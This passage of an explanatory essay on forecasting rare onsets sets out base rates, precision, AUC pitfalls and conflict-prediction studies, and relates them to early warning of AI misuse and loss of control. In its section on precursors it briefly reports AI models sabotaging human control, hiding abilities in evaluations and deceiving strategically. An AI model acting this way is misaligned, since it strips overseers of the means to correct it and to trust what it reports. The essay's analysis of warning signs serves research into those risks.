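# Why onsets are harder to predict than persistence, and what that means for AI warning signs

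## Onset, persistence and the arithmetic of rare events

An early-warning system is a forecast meant to prompt action. When a set of measurements rises, a government or aid agency tries to prevent the event, or at least prepares for it. The United Nations and national governments increasingly ask for such forecasts of armed conflict, but the forecasts have an uneven record. Paola Vesco, Michael Colaresi and Håvard Hegre, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), judged that the field had become much better at predicting that a conflict or a peace will continue, but that even sophisticated models still predicted changes poorly. This is partly because of what people can observe before a war begins, but a large part of the explanation is arithmetic that applies to any rare event.

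### What counts as an onset

A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, and a country at peace will almost certainly still be at peace. This tendency of a condition to continue from one period to the next is called persistence. An onset is the start of an event in a place that was quiet before, such as a war in a country that had been at peace. It is still an onset if other countries have fought wars or if this one fought a war long ago, though in the latter case it is also a recurrence. A first occurrence is an event of a kind that has never happened anywhere before, so nobody has a past case to learn from. The use of a nuclear weapon in war in August 1945 was a first occurrence. A country's first civil war is only an onset, because other countries have had many.

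Datasets use different conventions for how long a place must have been quiet before new violence counts as an onset. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) sets out the rules of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that counts deaths in organised violence. The dataset records new conflicts with more than 25 battle deaths, and restarts after one, two, three, five, ten or twenty quiet years. Users choose which gap to apply. One version of the data excludes onsets in countries already at war, while another counts a second rebellion as an onset even if the first continues. PRIO (2020) drops the 25-death threshold in its Conflict Recurrence Database and counts a recurrence whenever at least one calendar year separates the last violent event of one episode from the first event of the next.

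Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, define conflict much more loosely, as a single death in a month. They remove every later month of the same conflict from the data, so that a model's score doesn't improve when it predicts that fighting will continue. They also single out hard onsets, which are outbreaks in countries that have had no battle death for at least ten years, and call these the hard problem.

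These choices matter because they fix the base rate, which is how often the event happens per unit and period, ignoring any indicator. Mueller and Rauh count 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, a base rate of 3.8%. A stricter definition of onset would give a lower rate. For software, the natural unit is an amount of use rather than a country. The total amount of use, called exposure, determines how many opportunities there are for something to go wrong.

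Developers and governments now want early warning of AI events, several of which would be first occurrences. One is the first serious misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misuse as the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm, and separates harms that already happen, such as fraud with AI-generated content, from risks that have not yet materialised. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current capabilities insufficient for that. A third is the crossing of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works towards common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research.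 The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually and that early detection leaves time to intervene. It is an open question whether any indicator can rise before the first serious case, early and reliably enough for someone to act on it.

### Alarms, misses and lead time

A forecasting model usually gives each case a score, and the forecaster picks a cutoff above which the score counts as an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm that no event follows, and a missed event is one that no alarm preceded. Lowering the cutoff reduces missed events but increases false alarms.

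Three rates describe the result, and they are often confused. The hit rate is the share of events that had an alarm before them. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet cases in which an alarm went off. Precision is the share of alarms that come true. When an event is rare, nearly all alarms may be false even if the false alarm rate is only 10%. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, a column for general readers, mistakenly describe the false alarm rate as the share of warnings that did not materialise. Their 2021 paper defines it correctly.

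Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. A correct alarm one day ahead may come early enough to close a road but far too late to start a mediation. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026), a study of fungal and other disease warnings for growers, recommends reporting lead time alongside the share of events caught, the number of days on alert and the number of separate alerts. Without the counts of days and alerts, a system that is on alert all summer would appear to catch every event. The study also distinguishes alerts that were slightly mistimed from those unrelated to any event.

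Researchers often sum up a model's performance in a single number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case in which the event happened a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC needs no cutoff and does not depend on how common the event is. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* points out that, because of this second property, a model can have a high AUC and still have low precision among its top-ranked cases.

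### A forecast that is almost always right

The simplest forecast, called persistence, is that the next period will be like the present one. Forecasters use it as a minimum standard. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which AI agents build models of the El Niño climate cycle, treats a model that cannot improve on persistence as having no forecast skill. In conflict forecasting, this standard is hard to beat.

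In an invented world of 200 countries, 20 are at war this month and 180 are at peace. Each war has a 90% chance of continuing into the next month, and each peaceful country has a 0.5% chance of going to war. On average, the results for the next month are as follows:

| | At war next month | At peace next month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war now | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| At peace now | 0.9 | 179.1 | 180 |

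In an average month, the no-change forecast is wrong about the 2 wars that end and the 0.9 that begin, or 2.9 cases out of 200. It is more than 98% accurate, but it never predicts an onset, so over a year it would miss all of the roughly eleven wars that begin in this world.

Suppose a rival forecaster has found real signs of trouble and can name ten peaceful countries in which half of next month's onsets will occur. That would be a considerable achievement, since countries on the list are nine times as likely to go to war as the average peaceful country. But if the rival forecasts war in all ten, more than nine of the ten forecasts will be wrong. Total errors rise from 2.9 to 12 and accuracy falls to 94%, so by this measure the rival does worse than the rule that uses no evidence.

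Meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for eighteen American districts in the spring of 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult.

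Finley's forecasts did much better than chance. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, and Finley had warned of 28 of them. He also gave 72 false alarms, so his precision was 28%, against a base rate of 1.8%. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page on forecast verification, chance alone would have given about two correct tornado forecasts. Accuracy reflected neither his low precision nor his improvement on chance. Judging by accuracy, a casual reader would think Finley nearly perfect, while anyone who made Gilbert's comparison would think his forecasts worse than useless.

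A model built to minimise the number of wrong calls should forecast war only where war is more likely than not. With a base rate of 0.5%, if evidence raises a country's risk fifty-fold, to 25%, the model should still forecast peace. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths on a map grid, concludes that a general model tuned to minimise error is unlikely to predict an onset, because the reward is too small relative to the risk of being wrong. It suggests scoring quiet areas separately, with a large reward for predicting onsets.

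Forecasters can also give a probability distribution instead of a single number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting contest in which 87% of country-months in the data have no conflict deaths. The best single guess for a quiet country therefore tends to be zero or close to it, so the contest asked entrants for distributions. An expected 1.2 deaths might describe a place where one or two deaths are likely, or a place with a 1% chance of 120, and only the second calls for a warning. A distribution shows which it is. The chance of 120 deaths is still only 1%, though, and someone has to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

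### One detector at two base rates

How informative an alarm is depends on how common onsets are in the group being monitored. Suppose a detector catches 80% of onsets and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases, and is used on two groups of countries. Countries that have only just stopped fighting have a base rate of 40%, and countries that have long been at peace have a base rate of 0.2%. Both rates are close to those that Mueller and Rauh measured.

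| Per 10,000 cases | Just after a war | After a long peace |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 0.2% |
| Events | 4,000 | 20 |
| Events caught | 3,200 | 16 |
| False alarms | 600 | 998 |
| All alarms | 3,800 | 1,014 |
| Precision | 84% | 1.6% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

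An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by *h*/*f*, which here is 0.8/0.1, or 8. After a recent war, the odds rise from 2:3 to 16:3, which is a strong reason to act. After a long peace, they rise from 1:499 to 8:499. The alarm carries the same information in both groups, but an eightfold increase in a very small chance still leaves a small chance, and anyone who responds to every alarm after a long peace will do so about 63 times for each real onset.

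Improving the hit rate hardly helps. If the detector caught every onset after a long peace instead of 80%, precision would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.16%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached the same conclusion for computer security in 2000. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of which are affected by two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also cites studies of power stations and other plants, which found that operators lose faith in a device when around half of its alarms are false, and then ignore the real ones too.

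Medicine has real figures of this kind. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, on a rapid coronavirus test with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If 10% of the people tested are infected, 81.6% of positive results are correct, but that share falls to 2.0% if only 0.05% are infected. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems like this to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample was small and came from two hospitals and one university, but older studies of doctors have found much the same. Even people who use warning indicators professionally cannot rely on intuition to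 correct for the base rate.

The 2016 column by Mueller and Rauh gives an intermediate case for civil war. Their model used newspaper text to predict almost 90% of outbreaks a year ahead, with a false alarm rate of 20%. Civil war breaks out in roughly 2% of country-years, so the model would issue about twelve warnings for each one that comes true.

One response is to choose a narrower group of cases. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that the base rate for all pairs of countries is nearly useless, since most pairs have nothing to fight about, and that analysts should start from pairs already in a crisis. In the dataset Rao uses, 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. An indicator used within such a group can have respectable precision. But the analyst has to wait for a crisis to begin, which shortens the lead time, and the onset of the crisis is as hard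 to forecast as before.

### Why pooled scores mislead

A published score usually pools cases just after a war with cases after a long peace, which hides the difference between them in two ways.

By design, the AUC does not depend on the base rate. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.85 both after a recent war and after a long peace, but its precision is 84% in the first group and 1.6% in the second. A reader who has only the AUC cannot tell which precision to expect.

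Pooling countries at war with countries at peace can also raise the AUC. In the example of the 200 countries, the no-change forecast gives a score of 1 to every country now at war and 0 to every country now at peace. To calculate the AUC, each country that will be at war next month is paired with each country that will be at peace. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the first country has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The forecast ranks 94% of the pairs correctly and ties on nearly all the others, so its AUC is 0.97. Among the 180 countries now at peace, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The forecast has no ability to pick out onsets, but its pooled AUC is close to perfect because most pairs compare a country already at war with one at peace.

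*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) gives a general formula for the AUC a predictor would get from knowing only which group a case belongs to and how common the event is in that group. The formula also gives 0.97 for the 200 countries. The paper applies it to five collections of voice recordings, with 590 speakers in all, in which the share of people with depression ranged from 11% to 52%. Knowing only which collection a recording came from gives an AUC of 0.697. Models that used the voice scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on the pooled data, but between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing, on a collection left out of the training. The two tests weight the training data differently, so the drop can't all be attributed to models recognizing the collection. In a separate check, Polak and colleagues subsampled the collections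 until depression was equally common in each, and most of the gap between the two kinds of test disappeared.

*Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a pooled AUC of 0.83 for predicting when people have suicidal thoughts. Replacing every prediction with that person's average gives 0.86, so much of the model's score comes from knowing who is at risk. Within one person over time, the median AUC was 0.70. The authors regard this as acceptable because in practice a model would have a period in which to learn each person's baseline. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the people who need help. But an early-warning indicator has to predict timing, so 0.70 is the relevant figure. Similarly, the useful score for onset prediction is computed on quiet cases alone.

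### When there is no past case

Forecasters have some evidence to use even for a hard onset. A country may have had no war in living memory, but war has broken out in other previously peaceful countries, and forecasters can look for what those countries had in common. Mueller and Rauh note that the number of cases is small relative to the number of things one could measure, which limits how complex a model they can fit. They can still estimate a hit rate and test whether it holds in later years.

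Before an event has happened for the first time, only one of the quantities defined above can be estimated from data, the false alarm rate. That estimate holds only until a structural break, a change in the process that produces the data. The hit rate is the share of events caught, so it cannot be calculated without any events. Precision is also unknown because it depends on the hit rate and the base rate. The AUC cannot be calculated either, because it requires a randomly drawn case in which the event happened. The base rate is uncertain because a record with no events is compatible with a range of rates, and the width of that range depends on how much exposure the record covers.

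Fitting a model does not help if every case in the data is labelled "no event", because the model with the fewest errors is the one that never gives an alarm. It is 100% accurate until the event happens. Some conflict models have a milder form of the same defect. Hegre and colleagues describe an entry in their contest that cannot predict an outbreak because it estimates each country's future deaths from that country's own past. The model in *The geometry of conflict* likewise cannot forecast violence in a zone that has had none recently.

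Computer security has long had to deal with new kinds of attack, and Axelsson describes the two standard approaches. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks, so it catches those quickly and reliably but has difficulty with new ones. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, which gives it some chance of catching a new attack. But much unusual activity is harmless, so false alarms again become the main problem, and a patient attacker can gradually train the system to accept behaviour it should flag.

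The remaining option is to watch for precursors, which are milder or laboratory versions of the event that appear before it. Precursors supply cases to count, but using them assumes that the precursor and the event are connected closely enough for one to give warning of the other. The only direct test of that assumption would be to compare past events that had the precursor with past events that did not. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes this problem for AI. Researchers have seen models sabotage human control, hide their abilities in evaluations and deceive strategically. Existing studies have not established which combination of such behaviours would mean that a system is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are isolated failures in particular test settings.

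## What tests of conflict forecasting found

War has broken out in previously peaceful countries often enough for researchers to test indicators against real onsets. One study scores hard onsets separately. Most others test forecasts of which places will become more violent or how many people will die, and a model can do well on those tests without predicting any new wars.

### News text and hard onsets

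Mueller and Rauh collected 4.26 million news articles from 1989 to 2020 on about 190 countries. More than 80% came from BBC Monitor, a service that translates broadcasts, newspapers and social media from over 150 countries. The rest came from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and LatinNews.

The researchers reduced the news text to 30 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The method uses no information about war, and the researchers named the topics (terror, religion, trade and so on) only afterwards. For each country and month, they calculated the share of news on each topic, a running total of those shares in which older months count for less, and the total amount of text. A rival model used only three numbers from each country's conflict history: the months since the last battle death, since the last month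 with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500.

For every month from February 2005 to August 2020, Mueller and Rauh trained the models only on earlier data and then forecast the next month's onsets, as a real forecaster would have had to. They also re-estimated the topics each month so that later news could not influence an earlier forecast.

Conflict history ought to do well in such a test, because most onsets are relapses. The risk of a new outbreak is close to 40% just after violence stops. Beyond two years of quiet it is about 0.5% a month, and beyond ten years about 0.2%. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous conflict. The AUCs were as follows, with 95% intervals for the hard onsets:

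| Predictors | All onsets | Hard onsets |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

In the first column, adding news to three simple numbers about past violence does not improve the forecasts. On hard onsets, however, forecasts from those three numbers are no better than guessing, and all of the combined model's skill comes from the news. News becomes the better predictor once about 30 months have passed since the last conflict.

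The combined model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A decision tree divides the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's last battle death was more than a certain number of months ago. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that best separates months before an onset from other months. It measures the separation by Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of onsets in a group. The impurity is zero when a group contains only one outcome and greatest when the two are equally common. In a simplified tree that Mueller and Rauh print, the first question is whether a country has had little news about international relations. The risk of onset is 3.8% in the whole sample, 4.1% with little such news and 1.9% with more.

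The full forest has 400 trees, each up to eight questions deep and grown on a different random sample of the data. Questions about past violence usually come near the top because they separate the cases best. They put countries with a long peace in a group of their own. Conflict history barely distinguishes these countries from one another, so the remaining questions about them are mostly about news. The same news can therefore affect a tree's prediction differently depending on how long ago a country was at war. For example, the link between news about peace agreements and the risk of violence changes with the time since the last death.

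Methods that do not divide the cases in this way predicted hard onsets less well when conflict history was added to the text. The AUC of a logistic regression, which gives each predictor a single weight, fell from 0.74 with text alone to 0.64 with both kinds of evidence. A neural network's fell from 0.75 to 0.54. Adaptive boosting, another method based on decision trees, reached 0.81 with both, so the result is not specific to the random forest.

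Unsurprisingly, the terror topic takes up almost twice as large a share of the news before a hard onset as in other months, and religion also features more. News about economics, trade, transport and international relations becomes scarcer before an onset, and the forest uses this too. When such news returns in a country recovering from war, it indicates low risk, which helps to reduce false alarms.

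More conventional predictors did less well. A set that included political institutions, infant mortality and wars in neighbouring countries had an AUC of 0.69 on hard onsets, and a set based on commodity prices had 0.66. Both figures come from smaller samples, and the interval for the first is 0.54 to 0.84. Adding either set to the news and history predictors did not consistently improve the forecasts.

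Longer lead times weakened the result. For forecasts of a hard onset at any time in the next year, the model using text had an AUC of 0.73 and the one using history had 0.62, with overlapping intervals. The year-ahead model's AUC on all onsets was 0.96, higher than at one month, even though the AUC on hard onsets was lower.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the conflict being forecast. Mueller and Rauh repeated the test for conflicts with at least 50 deaths in a month. The model based on conflict history had an AUC of 0.83 even on hard cases, which in this version are countries that have had no conflict on that scale for ten years. Smaller clashes may already be under way in these countries, and the model includes the latest death count, so much of what it forecasts is the growth of a small conflict into a larger one.

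The paper also describes four countries, using an alarm level calculated from the costs of war and prevention. In Belarus, the model gave no warning of the violence that the Uppsala data record for August 2020. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose during the political crisis of 2014, which included an apparent coup attempt, but the data show no onset. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was above the alarm level for a long period before violence began. A test of forecasts only one month ahead counts most of those early warnings as false alarms, although they might have been the most useful for prevention.

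### Where and when in Colombia and Indonesia

Forecasts for whole countries are hard to act on, and detailed local data might allow better ones. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied Colombia and Indonesia because few other countries with so much violence have such good records. They forecast violence one year ahead in 1,023 Colombian municipalities for 1998 to 2005, and in similarly small Indonesian subdistricts for 2008 to 2014. For each place they used at least 350 predictors, including terrain, ethnic and religious composition, crop prices, rainfall, elections and past violence.

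Both countries had long histories of conflict, and the study does not measure onset in the strict sense. The nearest substitute is a sharp increase, defined as a rise of at least one standard deviation over the previous year (about 3.4 more incidents in Colombia and 4.7 in Indonesia). Such increases occurred in 4.4% of cases in Colombia and 3.3% in Indonesia. The study also forecast hot spots, places with five or more incidents in a year. The table gives the AUC for an average of four machine-learning methods.

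| Predictors | Hot spots, Colombia | Hot spots, Indonesia | Sharp increases, Colombia | Sharp increases, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the same event happened last year | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All predictors | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only predictors that never change | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Only predictors that change | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The first row shows persistence. Places that were very violent last year tend to be very violent this year, but knowing where violence jumped last year barely helps predict where it will jump next.

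With all predictors, the AUC for sharp increases in violence is 0.80 in Colombia and 0.84 in Indonesia. In Indonesia, a model that uses only unchanging characteristics does just as well (third row). Such characteristics cannot indicate in which year violence will rise, so a high AUC may not mean that a model works as an early-warning system.

A model can score well at predicting increases in violence without any information about timing, because some places have far more violence than others. Suppose one town averages twenty incidents a year and another has almost none. A jump of five incidents is fairly common in the first town and very rare in the second. A model that gives the first town a higher risk score every year will rank most jumps correctly, but its forecast for each town will be the same before a calm year as before a violent one.

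Blattman and colleagues tested timing directly by subtracting each place's own past average from its number of incidents and trying to forecast the remainder. The model explained about 1% of the variation in Indonesia. In Colombia, its errors were larger than those of a forecast that used none of the predictors.

The alarms would have been of little use. With the cutoff that maximised accuracy, the combined model caught about 5% of sharp increases in each country. A much lower cutoff caught 96% of them in Indonesia, but also triggered an alarm in 68% of the cases without one. At that cutoff, an alarm raised the probability of a sharp increase from 3.3% to only 4.6%.

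Data on droughts, price shocks and natural disasters seldom improved the score of the year-ahead forecasts and sometimes lowered it, even though other research links these events to violence and they might be expected to help predict its timing. They were more useful when Blattman and colleagues trained the models on half of the places over the whole period and forecast violence in the other half. In that test, the training data included the same droughts and price changes as the test data. A real forecaster has only past years to learn from, and next year's shock may be unlike any in those years.

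The study offers two interpretations. One follows the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who wrote in 1999 that "war is in the error term." On this view, the timing of violence may depend on accidents and on armed groups' calculations, which no dataset will capture. The other is that the record was too short and the data too slow, since most of the predictors were annual. Blattman and colleagues name newspapers, mobile phones and social media as possible sources of faster data, and cite earlier newspaper research by Mueller and Rauh as a successful example of forecasting conflict within countries.

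### The 2020 competition

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a public forecasting project run by researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO. Its first competition asked teams to forecast how the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa would change, rather than how high it would be. Teams had data up to August 2020 and forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021, for whole countries and for map grid cells about 55 km across.

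The organisers designed their own score, called TADDA (Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation). For each forecast, it takes the distance between the predicted and actual change on a logarithmic scale, and adds a penalty if the forecast had the wrong direction and missed by more than a small tolerance. A lower score is better. At the country level, every entry scored worse on TADDA than a forecast of no change anywhere.

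The entries were more useful than this suggests, because the result depends heavily on measuring errors as absolute distances. Suppose a quiet country has a 10% chance of an outbreak with nine deaths, a change of 2.3 on the logarithmic scale. A no-change forecast has an average absolute error of 0.23. If a forecaster instead predicts the expected change, which is also 0.23, the average absolute error rises to 0.41, because the forecast is now slightly wrong in the nine cases out of ten in which nothing happens. With squared errors, the forecast of the expected change does better, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.53 for the no-change forecast, because squaring gives much more weight to the one large miss.

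The independent scoring committee ranked the entries by squared error instead of TADDA, arguing that, with the settings chosen, no model could beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. The organisers replied that a model could in principle, and that some entries had done so on the map grid for some months. They also introduced a second version of the score that treats "no change" as a separate direction, so a no-change forecast can be wrong about direction.

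The entries did better on the other main measures. All the country-level entries beat the organisers' benchmark model in the forecasts for October 2020. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition...*, conclude that there is some signal of changes in violence months ahead, though they expect a limit to how far models can improve. Hegre and colleagues, looking back on the same competition, emphasise that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places, and that the no-change forecast beat most entries on common measures. The two accounts, which come from largely the same researchers, are compatible because most changes in the number of deaths happen in existing conflicts, so a model can anticipate some of those changes and still miss new outbreaks.

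In October 2020, during the six-month competition period, violence by Islamic State fighters in Mozambique spread into Tanzania. Most of the country-level models missed this outbreak, although an active insurgency next door made it a relatively favourable case for forecasters. A single outbreak in six months is too little evidence to measure anyone's ability to forecast onsets.

On the logarithmic scale, a rise from zero to ten deaths counts for about as much as a rise from ten to a hundred, so the score does not separate onsets from the escalation of existing wars. The committee recommended that future competitions treat the two separately.

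### The 2023/24 challenge

In the second competition, thirteen teams entered 24 models that forecast probability distributions. In June 2024 they submitted forecasts for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using the data that would have been available beforehand.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that there will be at most *x* deaths, and *y* is the actual number, then

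CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the size of the error in deaths. Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by reporting honest probabilities.

When an outbreak is rare, forecasting its correct probability improves a forecaster's score only slightly. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of an outbreak with ten deaths and a 90% chance of none. A forecaster who predicts zero deaths will average a score of 1.0, where lower is better. One who gives the correct probabilities will average 0.9, an improvement of 10%. In general, the percentage improvement equals the probability of the outbreak. For a long-peaceful country, where the base rate is 0.2% a month, the improvement is only 0.2%.

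Hegre and colleagues published scores for four simple benchmarks at the country level. The table gives the average CRPS, rounded to whole numbers.

| Benchmark | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 24 | 23 | 32 | 87 | 121 | 54 |
| Same as the last known month | 20 | 9 | 24 | 86 | 131 | 679 |
| The country's own last 12 months | 14 | 9 | 21 | 77 | 124 | 50 |
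| Same distribution for every country | 24 | 22 | 31 | 87 | 120 | 53 |

In 2018 and 2019, when fewer people died, a country's own recent past was a good guide. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the best of the four benchmarks gave every country the same forecast, drawn from twenty years of global data. It beat the others only slightly, and all four were badly wrong.

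The last-month benchmark's average error of 679 in 2023 probably came mostly from a war that ended. Hegre and colleagues attribute the benchmark's poor results from 2021 to 2023 to new wars, but this cannot explain 2023. Forecasting zero deaths everywhere gives an error equal to the average number of deaths, which was 54 per country per month that year, so a forecast can only be off by 679 on average if it predicts far too many deaths. The last known month was October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at its height, and a ceasefire followed in November. Assuming that deaths will stay at their last known level fails both when wars start and when they end, but under this scoring system the end of a war can produce much larger errors.

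As of February 2025, according to PRIO, a benchmark called Conflictology led the competition's interim standings for both countries and grid cells, ahead of every team. For a country, it treats the death counts of the last twelve months as the twelve equally likely outcomes for each future month. It therefore assumes that recent levels of violence will persist, and if all twelve counts are zero, it gives the onset of a war no chance.

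A Markov model came close behind at the country level. It estimates the chances of moving between states such as peace and war, so it can at least assign some probability to an onset. On the map grid, the models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) came next. They first estimate the probability that anyone will be killed and then, separately, how many. This separates onset from intensity, although the competition's main score combines them.

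A score measured in deaths depends mainly on large wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which compares a newer model with VIEWS, covers almost the same period, August 2024 to July 2025. In its data, 77 countries had conflict deaths, including 57,166 in Ukraine, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, 14,537 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 10,506 in Sudan. All of these wars had begun before August 2024. A 1% error in the forecast for Ukraine is about 570 deaths, more than twenty times the number that the Uppsala programme requires for a new conflict. A team could therefore improve its score more by refining its forecast for Ukraine than by anticipating several small wars.

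Recent work has also made forecasts of existing conflicts more precise. ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, finds past sequences of violence that resemble the current one and averages what happened next. The paper compares it with VIEWS along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells and ShapeFinder in 8, while 7 cells actually had that many. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's violence. The developers chose this single example, and ShapeFinder's 8 cells may not include all 7 of the actual ones. Fewer false alarms within a war zone would still help an aid agency decide which roads are safe. The improvement does not extend to places without recent violence, where ShapeFinder has no sequence to match.

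### How much the hard-onset result is worth

The best evidence that anyone can forecast hard onsets is therefore still Mueller and Rauh's AUC of 0.79. It comes from fifteen years of forecasts that used only information available at the time, and even the lower end of the interval is well above guessing. The score hardly changes when the researchers use 7 or 15 topics instead of 30, which makes it less likely to be the result of a lucky specification. The poor results from Colombia and Indonesia don't contradict it, because annual data on terrain and crop prices could not have captured a change in the news a month before an outbreak.

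However, the AUC may partly reflect where conflicts start rather than when. It compares a country about to have a hard onset with any other long-peaceful country in any month, so a model could get many of these pairs right by always giving Tunisia a higher risk than Iceland. Some of the signal does seem to concern timing. Mueller and Rauh report that many of the changes in news topics before an onset remain when they compare each country only with itself, and the estimated risk in Lesotho rose with the crisis. But they give no AUC for hard onsets within countries, so it is unknown how much of the model's performance comes from place and how much from timing.

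The events also include violence on a smaller scale than war. In the main test, a single death is enough to count as an event, and terrorist attacks are included. An indicator that predicts the first killing after ten quiet years may be valuable, since small conflicts can grow, but a high score on such events is not evidence that it would predict a civil war.

The model is better at identifying safe countries than dangerous ones, though here too the base rate explains much of its success. Among the 10,000 country-months with the lowest estimated risk, only 9 were followed by an onset. At the average risk of about 3% a month, there would have been about 300, but most of these cases are presumably countries with a long peace, and at their base rate of 0.2% there would have been only about 20.

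The greatest difficulty is precision, the share of alarms that are followed by an onset. An AUC alone does not determine precision, but it allows a rough estimate if the scores of onset cases and quiet cases follow bell curves of equal width. In that case, a model with an AUC of 0.79 catches about 44% of hard onsets at a cutoff with a 10% false alarm rate. At a base rate of 0.2% a month, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be followed by an onset the next month. That is still more than four times the rate from choosing countries at random. Such an alarm might justify a closer look by an analyst or a quiet diplomatic visit, but hardly an expensive intervention each time.

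Successful prevention could make a forecast look worse than it is. If a government acts on a warning and keeps the peace, the warning counts as a false alarm. Blattman and colleagues similarly note that some places may stay calm because security forces expected trouble and went there first. Correcting for this would require a record of who acted on which forecast. PRIO (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, but that its researchers rarely learn how, because of political sensitivities.

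## Why some onsets give a signal and others do not

Whether an onset gives warning depends largely on the process that leads to it. When a banking crisis builds through years of borrowing, the borrowing shows up in official statistics, but a general planning a surprise attack tries to hide the preparations. Forecasters in some fields have therefore done much better than those who try to predict new wars.

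### Debt that builds up in public

Financial crises are the best evidence that some onsets can be forecast. The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argued that crises grow out of booms. In good years, lenders and borrowers expect recent gains to continue, so banks lend more and borrowers bid up the prices of shares and houses. Higher prices make further lending look safe. When gains fall short of expectations, borrowers default and banks fail or stop lending. The debt builds up over years, and official figures record its growth.

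Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, tested this idea on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They place a country in the "red zone" for business lending if, over the past three years, business debt grew faster relative to GDP than in 80% of all country-years in the sample and share prices rose faster than in two-thirds of them. A separate red zone for households uses household debt and house prices. For business lending, the table shows how often a crisis followed.

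| Growth over the past three years | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and share prices both in the middle group | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Debt in the bottom fifth, share prices in the top third | 2.1% | 11.5% |
| Debt in the top fifth, share prices in the bottom third | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| Debt in the top fifth, share prices in the top third (red zone) | 13.3% | 45.3% |

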